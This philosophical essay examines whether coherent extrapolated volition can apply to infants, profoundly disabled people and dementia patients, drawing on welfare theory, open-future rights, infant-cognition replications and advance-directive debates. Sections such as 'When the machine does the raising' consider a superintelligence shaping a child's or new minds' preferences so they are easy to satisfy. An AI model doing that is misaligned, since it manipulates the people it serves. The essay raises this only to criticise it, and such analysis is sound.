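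The proposal also needs a rule for beings who do not exist yet. Moret would have the machine act at each moment on the volitions of those who exist then, adding new beings as they come into existence. He rejects the simpler rule of counting everyone who would exist after an action, because the machine could then create vast numbers of minds with easily satisfied wishes. A machine that helps raise a child could do something similar, since it can shape the preferences it must later satisfy.

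### Upgrading a model of the baby

Ana cannot reflect on her goals, so it may seem absurd to ask what she would conclude if she did. Moret replies that adults cannot work out their own extrapolated volitions either, since none of us has the knowledge, speed of thought or freedom from bias that the upgrades are supposed to supply. The upgrades would give both an adult and a squirrel the abilities they lack, though the squirrel needs more upgrades. This is a good reply to anyone who thinks a being must be able to do the extrapolation itself to have an extrapolated volition, but it doesn't show that the results for the squirrel would be as reliable as those for the adult.

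The machine would build a detailed model of each mind and apply the upgrades to the model, without interfering with anyone's brain. This allows Moret to set aside most of the dispute over whether an enhanced being is still the same individual, because someone can be included in the extrapolation base without being enhanced. It also removes part of the fear of super-infants, since the machine can find out what an upgraded Ana would want without producing one. But Yudkowsky was worried about what happens next. If the upgraded model wants Ana to become a super-infant and the machine grants individual wishes, Ana will soon be as strange as the model.

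Yudkowsky also feared that extrapolated animals would have preferences we would regret including. Moret agrees that nobody has any idea what a squirrel's extrapolated preferences would look like, but he doesn't think that ignorance of someone's wishes justifies leaving them out. He takes predators as the hardest case, since their extrapolated wishes might be violent. But the machine would also count the wishes of every potential victim, and the desire to escape intense suffering is probably the strongest any sentient being can have, so the victims' wishes would outweigh the predators'.

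This reply works well for the common decision. If an extrapolated Ana wanted to fill the solar system with warm milk, billions of people who wanted something else would outvote her. The reply works less well for Ana herself. If her strange wish concerns only her own life, it has no victims in the usual sense, and the strongest objections would come from her parents. How much weight the machine gives their objections depends on whether the dynamic is individual or collective, and counting every sentient being doesn't settle that.

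Moret does not recommend that anyone build his proposal. A nearly correct version might be worse than a cruder system, because it might create huge numbers of digital minds that it valued and then fail to recognise that they were suffering. People who want a machine that serves only humans might also react so badly that animals ended up worse off. Such a backlash is unlikely over human infants, since few people would resent their inclusion. But the risk from a nearly correct system applies to Ben on a small scale. A machine that misread his distress as excitement would do him more harm if it tried to follow his wishes than if it ignored them and followed a simple rule about keeping him comfortable.

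### Whether a simple mind has any wish about it

Yudkowsky's formula ends with the condition that wishes be "extrapolated as we wish that extrapolated". In an online discussion of whether a nematode worm has a coherent extrapolated volition (CEV), one participant objected that dogs and worms have no wish about how anyone should extrapolate them. Asking for a worm's CEV would then be like asking for the income per head of an abstract mathematical group. Another replied that the worm is the easy case because its goals hardly change, so extrapolating them just returns the goals it has now.

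Ana falls between these two descriptions. Like the worm, she has no opinion about how she should be extrapolated, but her goals, unlike the worm's, will change enormously. The reply given for the worm therefore doesn't apply to her.

A third participant suggested inferring an animal's wants from its behaviour, but only in situations the animal is fitted to deal with. Small fish are very good at getting what they need in the waters where they evolved, but in an aquarium they kill themselves in unexpected ways. Ben's behaviour is excellent evidence about which record to put on this afternoon, but almost no evidence about how he would want a civilisation to spend its resources, since he has never faced a choice of that kind.

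In a separate exchange, one person doubted that simpler creatures could be extrapolated. Another asked what evidence there was that humans are above the threshold and dolphins below it, and suspected that any technique reliable enough for humans would work on many other species. The two then realised that they had been discussing different failures. A machine might be unable to extrapolate a dolphin at all, or the extrapolation might succeed but show that the dolphin's wishes do not cohere with anyone else's. For infants, a more worrying third possibility is that the procedure might run smoothly but return a different answer each time.

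### The mind and the route

Let *m* stand for the mind at the start, with all its drives, beliefs and dispositions, and let *u* stand for a sequence of upgrades, from *u*₁ to *u*ₙ. Each upgrade turns one mind into another. The extrapolated preference is then

*E*(*m*, *u*) = *P*(*u*ₙ(… *u*₂(*u*₁(*m*)) …)),

where *P* reads off what the final mind prefers. If the upgrades do nothing, *E* is simply what the person prefers today. If one of them wipes the mind and installs a standard replacement, *E* is the same for everybody and *m* drops out. Yudkowsky's potted plant is a procedure of the second kind. Anyone who claims that an extrapolated wish belongs to Ana has to show that her mind has a real influence on it, compared with a choice of upgrades in which she had no part.

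Statistics offers a way to measure this. Suppose that we can score preferences as numbers, and that we put several minds through the same set of sequences. The variation in the scores divides exactly into two parts:

variance of *E* = average over minds of the variance across sequences + variance across minds of the average over sequences.

Variation in extrapolated values comes partly from the route the extrapolation takes and partly from the mind it starts from. Among adults with firm and different characters, differences between minds would probably account for a large part of the variation. The objection to extrapolating from infants' minds is that nearly all the variation would come from the route.

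An invented example shows how this could happen. An infant has drives for comfort, company and exploration, with strengths of 4, 3 and 2. Three upgrades change these strengths. Learning about the world adds 3 to exploration, and growing up with other people adds 3 to company. Self-control doubles whichever drive is strongest at the time, because the mind takes that drive for its true self and organises the rest around it. Two adults go through the same upgrades. The settled adult starts with comfort at 4, company at 12 and exploration at 6, and the torn adult starts with 4, 8 and 7. The table shows which drive ends up strongest.

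| Order of the upgrades | Infant | Settled adult | Torn adult |
|---|---|---|---|
| Learning, growing up, self-control | Company | Company | Company |
| Growing up, learning, self-control | Company | Company | Company |
| Learning, self-control, growing up | Exploration | Company | Exploration |
| Growing up, self-control, learning | Company | Company | Company |
| Self-control, learning, growing up | Comfort | Company | Company |
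| Self-control, growing up, learning | Comfort | Company | Company |

If the infant gains self-control first, comfort, which is in the lead, doubles to 8, and neither of the other drives can exceed that. If she learns about the world first, exploration rises to 5 and then doubles to 10. The same baby can therefore end up devoted to comfort, company or exploration, depending on the order of the same three improvements. The settled adult ends up devoted to company in all six cases, because his strongest drive leads by 6 and neither learning nor growing up adds more than 3 to another drive.

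To measure how much the starting mind affects the result, we can add a second infant with the first one's numbers swapped, so that comfort is at 3 and company at 4. We score each result as 1 if company wins and 0 if it doesn't. Over the six orders, the first infant averages one half and the second five sixths. The difference between the two infants accounts for one eighth of the total variance, and the order of the upgrades accounts for the other seven eighths. For two settled adults, one devoted to company and the other equally devoted to comfort, the starting mind accounts for all of the variance.

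The example satisfies neither of the conditions Railton relied on. He needed the final result not to depend on the order of small changes, but here it does, because the effect of self-control depends on what is already there when it is applied. Learning and growing up only add to a drive, so swapping those two changes the result only when self-control comes between them. Self-control, the upgrade that causes the problem, makes a person more like their better self, and it needs an existing idea of a better self to guide it.

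### Degrees of indeterminacy

A defender of extrapolation can point to the last column, where the result for the torn adult, a competent person with ordinary motives, also depends on the order. Many real adults are torn between work and family, or between a faith and their doubts, and small accidents decide which side wins. If people whose results depend on the order have no extrapolated volition, then many adults have none either. On this reply, infants differ from adults only in how much their results vary, which Yudkowsky calls spread.

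The reply is largely right, but the difference in degree is big enough to matter. One of the six orders changes the torn adult's result, and it only moves him between two aims he already holds strongly. Three of the six lead the infant away from company, and in one of those three the result follows her weakest drive.

One might also argue that adults differ in kind because they can choose the route. The torn adult could say that he wants to learn more about the world before he settles what sort of person to be. The worm has no such wish about extrapolation. Few adults have considered which should come first, and most would find the question baffling, but a machine could work out an answer from their related opinions, such as that nobody should make a vow before they understand it. Ana has no such opinions, so the designer has to choose the route.

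The designer could require that self-control come last. In the example, the infant would then always end with company. But the result still wouldn't be hers, because the designer would also have to choose the size of each upgrade, and nothing in the infant's mind favours one size over another. If growing up with others added 1 instead of 3, the infant would end with exploration, while the settled adult would stay with company.

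Smaller upgrades are more promising. If learning and growing up each added only half a point, the infant would end with comfort in all six orders, because comfort leads by a full point at the start. An extrapolation can therefore be reliable for a very simple mind as long as it doesn't go far. A machine could safely correct the infant's mistake about where the milk is, or work out that Ben would enjoy music he has never heard. It would run into difficulties if it tried to derive a political philosophy from either mind.

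A machine might instead accept only those wishes that are present at the end of every route. In the example, all six final minds still want comfort to some extent, since no upgrade weakens that wish. This would explain why Ana's objections to pain are safer to act on than her positive plans. However, all six also want company more than the infant did, because every route includes growing up with other people. A designer who saw only the six results might conclude that the infant already had a strong wish for company, when half or more of that wish's final strength came from the procedure.

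### What a six-month-old's mind contains

A real baby has far more than three drives. If Ana's mind already contained something like a sense of right and wrong, different ways of extrapolating from it might lead to much the same values, as they do for the settled adult. A famous line of research seemed to show that babies do have the beginnings of such a sense.

Hamlin, Wynn and Bloom (2007), in *Social Evaluation by Preverbal Infants*, showed babies a wooden shape with large eyes that tried to climb a hill and failed. In some scenes a second shape pushed the climber up from behind, and in others a third shape pushed it back down. An experimenter then offered each baby the helper and the hinderer and noted which one the baby reached for. All 12 six-month-olds chose the helper, and so did 14 of the 16 ten-month-olds.

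To check whether the babies just liked to see things go up, the researchers replaced the climber with an object that had no eyes and didn't move by itself, and the preference disappeared. In a further experiment, babies tended to prefer the helper to a neutral shape, and the neutral shape to the hinderer, which suggested that they were drawn to help and put off by obstruction. Many people took the results as evidence that moral judgement begins to form before language or teaching.

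Other laboratories then had mixed success in repeating the finding. ManyBabies, a network of infant researchers who run the same experiment in many places at once, organised a much larger test. *Infants' Social Evaluation of Helpers and Hinderers* (Lucca and colleagues, 2025) reports the results. The researchers fixed their methods and predictions in advance and tested 1,018 babies in 37 laboratories on five continents. After exclusions they analysed 567, aged between five and a half and ten and a half months. When the climber was a character with a goal, 49.34 per cent of the babies chose the helper. When it was an inanimate object, 55.85 per cent chose the shape that had pushed it up. Neither figure differed reliably from an even split or from the other.

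Luck alone doesn't explain the first result very well, since twelve babies choosing at random would all pick the helper only about once in 4,000 attempts. But small samples tend to exaggerate effects, and journals are more likely to print striking findings. The larger study has a weakness too, because it lost 44 per cent of the babies it tested. The paper concludes that the preference is weaker than earlier work suggested, appears later, or does not exist. A machine that has to model Ana's mind should assume she has no preference for helpers until there is better evidence.

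Even the original result would not have supported much. A baby who reaches for a helpful shape may like helpers because they are useful. To arrive at a concern for strangers, an extrapolation would have to generalise that liking far beyond anything the baby has met. It could do this in several ways, and might end at impartial kindness or at loyalty towards whoever helps one's own side. The preference would have made some of Ana's possible futures more likely, but it would not have made one of these two more likely than the other.

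A lot remains in her starting mind. Her attachments, likes and fears are a good basis for deciding how to treat her today, and she is learning very fast.

### Newborns and theories of welfare

Philosophers have met the same difficulty in studying well-being, or what makes a life go well for the person living it. Subjectivists hold that a thing is good for someone only if that person has the right sort of favourable attitude to it. Kelley (2021) explains in *The Welfare-Nihilist Arguments against Judgment Subjectivism* that they are motivated by the thought that it seems wrong to call something good for a person who has no interest in it at all. Dale Dorsey requires a demanding attitude, holding that a thing is good for you if and only if you would believe it to be good for you once your beliefs about your own good were coherent and you had fully considered what the thing might be like.

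Newborns have no beliefs about what is good for them. Yet their lives can plainly go well or badly, so the theory seems false of them. Eden Lin made this argument in the 2017 paper *Against Welfare Subjectivism*. The obvious response is to restrict the theory to people who can form such beliefs and say that babies' welfare depends on something simpler, such as the balance of pleasure over pain.

In *Sophisticated Theories of Welfare*, Lin argues that the restriction fails. He imagines a newborn called Baby whose life is full of pleasure and almost free of pain. Baby eventually acquires the capacity to value things but doesn't use it for a while, and his pleasures and pains stay the same. If the demanding theory starts to apply to him on the day he acquires this capacity, nothing is good for him any longer, because he doesn't yet value anything, and his welfare falls from very high to zero.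 Merely gaining an ability can't plausibly do that to someone. Lin concludes that the demanding theory is false of adults too.

The argument has a narrower target than the title of the 2017 paper suggests. Lin calls a theory sophisticated if it requires abilities such as judging that something is good. Two theories he calls simple are that welfare consists in pleasure and that it consists in getting what one desires. The case of newborns therefore refutes only those desire theories on which a desire must pass through a considered judgement before it counts. Extrapolated volition looks like one of these if we treat it as an account of what is good for a person.

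Dorsey accepts the sudden change and tries to explain it. According to Kelley, he replies that things that are good for a being must stand in a certain friendly relation to it, and that this relation differs between kinds of being. For a dog or a baby it may be quite simple. Once a child can value things, she becomes a different kind of being, and her values then determine what is good for her. Kelley thinks that some adults are a problem for Dorsey's theory even if this reply works for babies. He imagines Felicity, a philosopher with a happy marriage and close friends who has become convinced that nothing is good or bad for anyone. She can judge what is good for her, and she judges that nothing is. Dorsey's theory implies that her happy life does her no good at all, and he cannot reply that she is a different kind of being.

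Other subjectivists have tried to build the difference between babies and adults into a single theory. The draft *In defence of welfare subjectivism* holds that what is good for a person depends on their own judgements about it if they can make any, and otherwise on their desires. Ishida (2024), in *Welfare Subjectivism, Sophistication, and Procedural Perfectionism*, proposes a more general rule, that a thing is good for someone in proportion to how strongly they favour it, counting only the most sophisticated kind of favourable attitude they can have. One attitude is more sophisticated than another if everyone who can have the first can also have the second, but not the reverse. For example, anyone who can judge a thing valuable can also be attached to it, but a newborn may be attached to things without being able to judge them valuable. The attitude that counts might be satisfaction with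 life as a whole for an ordinary adult and pleasure for a newborn.

Ishida includes people with profound cognitive impairments, and under the rule nobody has to regard Ben's welfare as lower than other people's, or as undefined, just because he can't form a view of his life as a whole. His pleasure in music is good for him in the full sense. But in its strict form the rule still has trouble with Baby. If a treatment gave Ben the ability to judge his life as a whole, his baths would stop being good for him when it took effect, and would become good for him again only if they contributed to his satisfaction with his life. Ishida admits that it may sound extreme to call pleasure irrelevant to adults, and offers milder versions in which the simpler attitudes keep some weight. These versions seem preferable, since the treatment wouldn't have changed Ben's enjoyment of the water.

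A theory of welfare is different from a goal for a superintelligence, and Moret says his own proposal is not meant to explain what goodness is. But the dispute still affects how much extrapolation infants need. If Ana's pleasures and attachments already make her life go well, a machine can look after her by learning what comforts and interests her, without a wiser Ana's approval. It would need the wiser Ana only for questions that her present attitudes don't cover, such as how she should be educated. Those questions will come up within a few years, and by then she will be starting to form her own opinions.

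## Extrapolating the adult an infant will become

Ana's parents have to choose her first language, where she grows up and most of the people she learns to trust before she can have opinions about them. If her mind at six months can't guide these choices, a machine could predict her mind at thirty and use that instead. On this view, Ana's extrapolated volition is that of the adult she will become, and the machine should do now what that adult will later want it to have done.

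The view replaces an imaginary Ana with the adult she will probably become. Nobody has to decide how much learning or self-control to add to a model of a baby, because Ana will gain both over eighteen years of ordinary life. As an adult, she will also have to live with what other people did to her as a child, which gives her a better claim to judge it than an idealised mind that bears none of the consequences.

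### Consent that comes later

Parents make children eat vegetables, go to bed and sit still for injections, and may use some force if a child refuses. *Special Agents*, an essay on parental authority, points out that the same relationship between adults would count as oppression. One defence is that the child will agree in the end. In a 1972 essay on paternalism, the philosopher Gerald Dworkin compared a parent's restrictions to a wager that the child will later recognise the restrictions as wise.

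This fits Yudkowsky's account of volition well, since part of the case against giving Fred box A is that he would later regret it. Yudkowsky also suspects that if people routinely modified themselves, they would treat regret after a change of character much like regret after learning where the diamond was. Growing up changes a person's character more than almost anything else. If he is right, the adult Ana's judgment of her childhood should count nearly as much as Fred's judgment of the boxes.

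Parents don't have their child's permission now just because she will agree in twenty years. A surgeon who operates on an unwilling adult can't defend himself by predicting that she will thank him. Later consent is more useful as evidence, since parents who have good grounds to expect their daughter's gratitude have some reason to think they are treating her well.

### Keeping her future open

It is hard to predict what Ana will want as an adult. Joel Feinberg's 1980 essay "The Child's Right to an Open Future" offers a way to protect her without predicting it. Millum, in *The Foundation of the Child's Right to an Open Future*, explains that Feinberg thought children hold some adult rights in trust, and that adults should save these rights until the child can exercise them. A two-month-old baby cannot walk down the street, but anyone who cut off her legs would already have violated her right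 to do so. Similarly, where humanity's future depends on decisions it hasn't yet made, Yudkowsky wants CEV to leave the options open and wait.

In *Wisconsin v. Yoder*, a well-known test of a child's right to an open future, the US Supreme Court allowed Amish parents to take their children out of school after the eighth grade. *A Friendly Critique of a Child's Right to an Open Future* (Bandman, 2001) presents the case as the story of a fifteen-year-old who had no right to decide on her own education.

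Millum distinguishes three readings of how much has to stay open. On a strong reading, adults must protect, as far as they can, every option the grown child might permissibly choose. A moderate reading requires only a reasonable range of skills and options, and a weak one protects only the development of the child's capacity to make choices. Millum argues that Feinberg's method leads to the strong reading, because it gives no reason to protect some options and not others, and that the strong reading is implausible. While Ana practices the piano, she isn't learning to swim, and parents who insisted on keeping every option open could not teach her anything thoroughly.

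He also denies that Ana's future autonomy gives anyone duties today, because respecting someone's autonomy means respecting what they decide now. In his example, Amitabh refused yesterday to lend Bailu his pen and would refuse again tomorrow, but today he says yes, so she has his permission. Ana makes no autonomous decisions yet for anyone to respect. In *No right to an open future*, Millum concludes that the sound claims people make in the name of this right rest on the child's interests or on other, uncontroversial rights. If he is correct, a machine raising Ana should find out which options it would be good for her to have, and predicting what the adult will say answers only part of that question.

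### Two upbringings

Ana could become different adults depending on how she is raised, so "the adult Ana will become" does not pick out just one. Suppose her parents must choose between two upbringings. In A, she grows up in a close-knit farming community and leaves school at fourteen. In B, she grows up in a city and stays at school until eighteen. The machine predicts how each resulting adult would rate both lives out of ten. The numbers are invented.

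| | Rating of A | Rating of B |
|---|---|---|
| Adult from A | 9 | 4 |
| Adult from B | 3 | 8 |

Each woman prefers the life she had. If the machine has to choose the upbringing rated most highly by the adult it produces, it will choose A, by 9 to 8. But the two women may not use the scale in the same way. If life on the farm merely teaches people to speak warmly, so that they add a point to every rating, the first woman's real ratings are 8 and 3, and the two upbringings tie.

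The machine might instead try to minimise regret. If regret means wishing for the life one missed, neither woman has any, so the rule can't decide between the upbringings. Decision theorists define regret differently, as how far a choice falls short of what a given judge thinks best. Choosing A falls five points short by the city woman's ratings and choosing B falls five points short by the farm woman's, while neither falls short by the other woman's ratings. The worst case is five points either way, so the choices tie again. Averaging the two women's ratings also produces a tie, with each upbringing at 6.

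Someone who agrees with Feinberg would try to keep both lives available. The ratings alone don't show how to do this, because it depends on how easily an adult can switch. This favours B, since a woman from the city could probably join the farm at twenty, while a woman who left school at fourteen would need many years to become a doctor. Yet B also takes away the city woman's wish for farm life, which she rates at 3 and will almost certainly never choose. Millum includes preferences, along with capacities, skills and options, among the things that an upbringing influences.

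A mixed upbringing, with school in town and summers on the farm, might produce a woman who can live either life and rates both at 6. She would have the most open future of the three women but would like her life least. Whether she would be better off than the contented farmer depends on how much having a choice is worth, and the three women would probably disagree about that too.

Ana's parents can wrong her by how they raise her. An upbringing that included regular beatings would wrong her even if it produced a woman who was proud to have survived them, because she already exists and can already suffer. This makes it hard to accept Heyd's view in *The Intractability of the Nonidentity Problem*, which comes close to implying that her parents can't go wrong. Heyd starts from the argument that an act cannot harm people who would never have existed without it, and extends it to what he calls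 biographical identity. On his view, parents do nothing wrong by raising a child under one such identity, even if another would have been more advantageous.

### Being glad and having chosen well

Harman (2009), in *"I'll Be Glad I Did It" Reasoning*, explains how someone can reasonably prefer the life she had even though another choice would have been better for her. Her main example is a couple deciding whether to give their deaf baby, Stevie, a cochlear implant. If they refuse, he will very likely become a happy deaf adult whose friendships and character have been shaped greatly by his deafness, and both he and his parents will be glad they refused. Harman thinks they should choose the implant anyway, because their later gladness would come from love for the particular man Stevie had become, and they don't yet love him as that man while he is a baby.

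Harman acknowledges that it is controversial to call deafness worse for a child, and many deaf advocates reject the claim, but her general point doesn't depend on it. She also describes a fourteen-year-old who is thinking of having a baby. The girl can expect to be glad of her choice whether she has a baby now or waits, because she will love the child she has, even though it would be a different child if she waited. This doesn't make it reasonable to have a baby at fourteen.

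The argument depends on a difference between beliefs and preferences. If Ana knew that in ten years, with better evidence, she would believe that a bridge was unsafe, she should probably believe it now, because whether the bridge is safe doesn't depend on when she asks. But what a person can reasonably prefer depends partly on whom she loves, and whom she loves changes. In *Replies*, Wallace also connects the strongest way of affirming the past with attachment to people and projects. Bioethics Today's *The Impossibility of Regret* quotes his view that someone can consistently be glad of her own disability and choose that her children not have it.

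This is a problem for Yudkowsky's comparison between changing one's character and learning where the diamond is. Fred learns a fact when he opens box A, but on the farm Ana would also acquire attachments, which would raise her rating of farm life even if she learned nothing new about it. *Transformative Experiences and Reliance on Moral Testimony* (2015) makes a related point about a woman who grew up deaf. If she is glad to be deaf because she doesn't identify with the hearing person she would have been, her gladness is no evidence that hearing wouldn't have improved her life.

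Harman also describes a case that counts against choosing whichever option people will be more glad of. Mary has four children and is barely coping. With a fifth, she and the other four would be considerably worse off, but she would love the new child so much that she couldn't bear the thought of its not existing. If she stops at four, she will be glad, but much more mildly, because prudence stirs less passion than love. A machine that compared only the strength of these attitudes would favor having the fifth child. It might make the same mistake if it chose the farm because 9 is more than 8.

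Later gladness is still often good evidence that a choice was right. Harman thinks she reasons soundly when she decides to stay in and work on a paper because she will be glad tomorrow that she did. The work will make things better, which is both why she should do it and why she will be glad. Vaccinating Ana is similar. The women from the farm and the city would both be glad of it because it protected them from disease. The adult's verdict is most useful where every adult Ana might become would agree. Even then it is not proof, since Harman leaves open whether people can reasonably regret a choice that was right.

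### When the machine does the raising

A superintelligence might have far more control than human parents over how a child turns out. If its goal is to satisfy the adult Ana becomes, it can either provide what she will want or raise her to want things that are easy to provide. Suppose upbringing C teaches Ana to be delighted by a quiet room and regular meals, and that as an adult she rates her life at 10. C does better than A and B on self-endorsement and produces no regret.

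Harman mentions a drug that leads people to make terrible choices and feel happy about each one. She dismisses their gladness because it is unreasonable. But the woman from C need not be deluded, since she may know exactly how other people live and still prefer her quiet room. Her approval is still poor evidence, because the training would have produced it however good or bad the life was. But the designers can't say how bad the life is without some idea of what is good for Ana that doesn't come from the woman from C.

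The right to an open future gives Ana only partial protection. If C stunted her ability to reason, it would violate even the weak reading of the right. But a machine could teach her to reason well and leave her every option, while making sure that she wanted none of them. Consulting the other possible adults might help, since the women from the farm and the city might rate C at 2. But the list of possible adults has no natural limit, and a machine able to design a contented woman could also design a thousand variations on her.

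Moret faces a parallel problem with the easily satisfied minds that a machine might create. He proposes that the extrapolated volitions of existing beings determine which new minds the machine creates. Because the machine must later serve the new minds too, existing beings would have good reason, once their volitions were extrapolated, to oppose creating easily satisfied ones. In Ana's case, the future satisfaction of the woman from C would be no argument for C, because only those who exist now have a say, and Ana's parents would surely object to C.

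Ana exists now too, and she should have the largest say. But her present mind doesn't firmly determine what kind of woman she should become, so in practice other people would decide. The remedy stops the machine from creating the approval it acts on, but it also means that the adult Ana's volition no longer settles how to raise her.

Perhaps no upbringing can avoid this entirely. Schroeder (2020), in *Treating like a child*, argues that parents help shape who their child becomes, and so help determine which choices will count as her own. He thinks this is why parents in a committed, forward-looking relationship with their child may steer her in ways that a stranger may not. A machine that cared for Ana every day for eighteen years might have such a relationship with her, and so might seem entitled to steer her too. But Schroeder claims only that such influence need not violate a child's autonomy,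 and he leaves room for other objections. An obvious one is that a machine that teaches Ana to want little so that it can easily satisfy her is not doing it for her sake.

### Whether childhood is only preparation

Judging a childhood by the adult's verdict treats it mainly as preparation. Tamar Schapiro's "What Is a Child?" (1999) describes childhood as a predicament in which a person does not yet have a will of her own. Schroeder explains that, on this view, nothing adults do to a young child can truly go against her will. Schapiro softens this for older children, who gain control over one area of life at a time. For example, a father lets his two-year-old choose her own pyjamas as long as they suit the weather. Schroeder doubts that children ever fully master even one area. His own children could choose pyjamas at two, but now that they are older, jealousy over each other's colours still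 gets in the way. He adds that many people in their twenties, or in a mid-life crisis, are also searching for themselves, and this does not entitle others to run their lives.

Even if Ana has no will in Schapiro's sense, she feels pain and pleasure, and the adult she becomes may be a poor judge of how much they matter. Harman discusses a case from the philosopher Derek Parfit in which a patient wakes on Sunday, unsure whether he had a very painful operation on Saturday or is about to have a less painful one. He hopes it was the Saturday operation, because then the pain is over, although on Thursday he would have chosen the Sunday one. Harman thinks it can be reasonable to prefer past pain to future pain. If so, the adult Ana may reasonably care little about how much her childhood hurt.

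Suppose harsh training would make each of Ana's eighteen years of childhood worth 3 points and each of her sixty adult years worth 9, while a gentle upbringing would make every year worth 8. If the adult Ana counts only her adult years, she will prefer the harsh training, by 540 points to 480. If she also counts her childhood, the gentle upbringing scores higher, by 624 to 594. It would still score higher if she counted each childhood point as only 70 per cent of an adult point.

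There may be no such rate of exchange, a problem Patrick Tomlin raises in "Saplings or Caterpillars?" A sapling needs what a tree needs, but a caterpillar eats leaves and becomes a butterfly, which drinks nectar. Tomlin argues that if we measure children's well-being by the same standard as adults', children are worse off than adults, and if the standards differ, we cannot compare the two. If children are like caterpillars, the adult Ana cannot work out whether her success made up for a miserable childhood.

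Anca Gheaus argues that childhood has goods of its own and that children have some valuable abilities to a greater degree than adults. An afternoon of make-believe can be good for a four-year-old even if it teaches her nothing. The law already takes some account of children as they are now. The United Nations Convention on the Rights of the Child gives any child who can form her own views the right to express them on matters that affect her (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, *Children's Rights*). Wall (2008) would go further by grounding human rights in people's responsibility to one another instead of in autonomy, so that they fit people of every age. It seems sensible to give the adult Ana a large say over her schooling, which mostly affects her later life, but very little over how she spends an afternoon at age four.

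### Children who will die young

Suppose doctors discover that Ana has an incurable disease and will die when she is about five. She will never become an adult whose values the machine could extrapolate. The machine could instead model the woman Ana would have become if she were healthy, but that woman would have wanted Ana to have an education and savings, while a child with a few years left needs company, play and relief from pain. Ana's life can still go well or badly, even though it isn't preparing her for adulthood.

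When the child might survive, the view can give misleading advice. Suppose a painful two-year treatment saves one child in ten, and all the survivors grow up glad they had it. A machine that consults only the adults who will exist will find unanimous approval, because the other nine children suffered through the treatment and died before adulthood. Parents may still be right to try the treatment, but the survivors' gratitude is not enough to show that.

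Rights in trust belong to children whom others expect to become autonomous, so a dying child doesn't have them. But Feinberg also recognised rights that children share with adults, such as the right not to be assaulted, and rights to care that children have because they depend on others. Neither kind depends on the child becoming an adult, and similar rights would protect Ben. Millum remarks that it would be wrong to cut off a child's legs, even if nobody ever expected him to walk, unless there was a pressing medical need. For the same reason, it is wrong to frighten Ben or take away his music even though he won't be able to complain about it later.

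Beyond this, the view applies to Ben only if somebody changes him. If a machine could give him language and the ability to reason, we could consult the man he would become, who would very likely be glad of the change. Without it, Ben would go on enjoying his music and warm baths and would never wish to be that man. The choice resembles the one between the farm and the city, except that only the changed man could give a rating, and he would exist only if the machine had already been used. His approval could justify the treatment only if someone first showed that Ben's present life lacks something he ought to have.

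## Dementia: the earlier self or the present self

Clara, a former headmistress, has been a competent adult for most of her life, so nobody has to predict or invent a competent self for her. Suppose that at seventy, soon after her dementia diagnosis, she signed a document refusing antibiotics once she could no longer recognise her children. At eighty she has pneumonia. She mistakes her daughter for a nurse and asks when she can go back to the garden. If her doctor gives her antibiotics, he overrules her earlier self, but if he follows the document, he lets a cheerful woman die of a curable illness.

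### The case for the earlier self

Philosophers usually discuss this choice through the case of Margo, a woman in her fifties with Alzheimer's disease. Andrew Firlik, a medical student who visited her regularly, described her in a medical journal in 1991. She said she enjoyed reading mysteries, though her place in the book jumped around from day to day, and she painted much the same picture again and again. Firlik thought she was one of the happiest people he had known.

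In his 1993 book *Life's Dominion*, the legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin imagines that Margo, while still competent, had written a document in which she refused treatment for any other life-threatening illness if she developed Alzheimer's, or even asked to be killed in that case. He argues that respect for her autonomy requires others to follow the document, however happy she now is.

Dworkin distinguishes experiential interests from critical interests. Experiential interests are in enjoyable experiences, such as eating well or watching a favourite film. Critical interests concern what makes a life a good one, such as being close to one's children or doing worthwhile work. Someone who loses her taste for films misses some pleasure, but if she stops caring about her children, she is making a mistake by her own earlier standards. Margo's experiential interests favour keeping her alive. Dworkin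 thinks she can no longer form opinions about her critical interests but still has them, and that years of dependence can damage them without her noticing.

Dworkin calls the authority of Margo's earlier choice precedent autonomy. He points out that we let competent people do things that are plainly bad for them, such as smoking, and concludes that autonomy protects people's ability to shape their lives according to their own character and convictions. If we respected people's choices because they usually know what is good for them, we would have little reason to follow the document, since Margo had never lived with dementia when she signed it. When a competent patient changes her mind, she uses her ability to shape her life again, and her new decision replaces the old one. In his view, Margo has lost that ability, so her present wishes don't cancel the document. He accepts that there may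 be other good reasons to treat her as she now wishes, but says this would still violate her autonomy.

The philosopher Govert den Hartogh supports this by comparing Clara with the biblical Saul, who became Paul, in a passage that Wijsbek and Nys (2022) quote at length in *On the Authority of Advance Directives for People with Severe Dementia*. He argues that Saul's values stopped determining Paul's interests because Paul had rejected them. Clara never rejected her values, which have only "disappeared beyond the horizon", and he thinks they still determine what her life means to her. Many families reason this way about smaller things. If Clara had been a strict vegetarian for fifty years, her daughter would probably object to a nursing home that served her meat, even if Clara asked for more.

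A machine that followed Dworkin's view would extrapolate from Clara at seventy. By then she had held settled opinions for decades, so the spread would be fairly small. But her brain has since changed, so the machine would have to reconstruct those opinions from letters, records and other people's memories, which may be inaccurate.

### The case for the present self

The law professor Rebecca Dresser replied to Dworkin in a 1995 article, "Dworkin on Dementia". She doubts that most people live by a plan that their last years could spoil. Many take life as it comes, and a binding document would stop them from changing their minds later. Nobody has to tell the people who sign such documents what life with dementia is like, whereas a surgeon must explain an operation before a patient can consent to it. If the woman's document were followed, she would die, losing a life she now enjoys for the sake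 of interests she no longer cares about.

Emily Walsh, whose work Wijsbek and Nys discuss, takes the point about information further. She calls dementia a transformative experience, which changes the standards by which a person judges it. Someone who now despises children's television may come to love it, and many people expect dementia to be worse than it turns out to be. Wijsbek and Nys reply that people can learn a good deal about dementia from relatives who have it, and that many patients are in fact unhappy. They also point out that some people dread losing their minds more than they dread suffering. Den Hartogh, for example, says that for him, being happy with the Teletubbies would be the culmination of the horror.

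These replies work for only some directives. If Clara at seventy could watch a film of herself at eighty, laughing in the garden, her reaction would depend on why she had refused antibiotics. If she had refused because she expected ten years of terror, she might tear up the document. She would be like Fred, who asked for box A because he was wrong about where the diamond was. If she had refused because she couldn't bear the thought of someone leading her around a garden by the hand, the film would only confirm her decision. A machine that followed Dworkin would therefore need her reasons for signing, which a signed form may not include.

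Agnieszka Jaworska attacks a different part of Dworkin's argument, his claim that patients like Margo can no longer exercise autonomy. In "Respecting the Margins of Agency" (1999), she argues that autonomy requires the capacity to value, not a view of one's whole life. A person who merely wants something need not mind losing the desire, but a person who values it thinks it would be a mistake to stop caring about it, and her self-respect depends partly on living up to it. A person can value something in this way even if she hardly remembers last week. One of Jaworska's examples is an academic with Alzheimer's whom the psychologist Steven Sabat studied. The man dismissed the group activities at his day centre as "filler" but took pride in helping with Sabat's research. He couldn't have organised the research himself, but Jaworska thinks other people can do the planning as long as the patient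 supplies the values.

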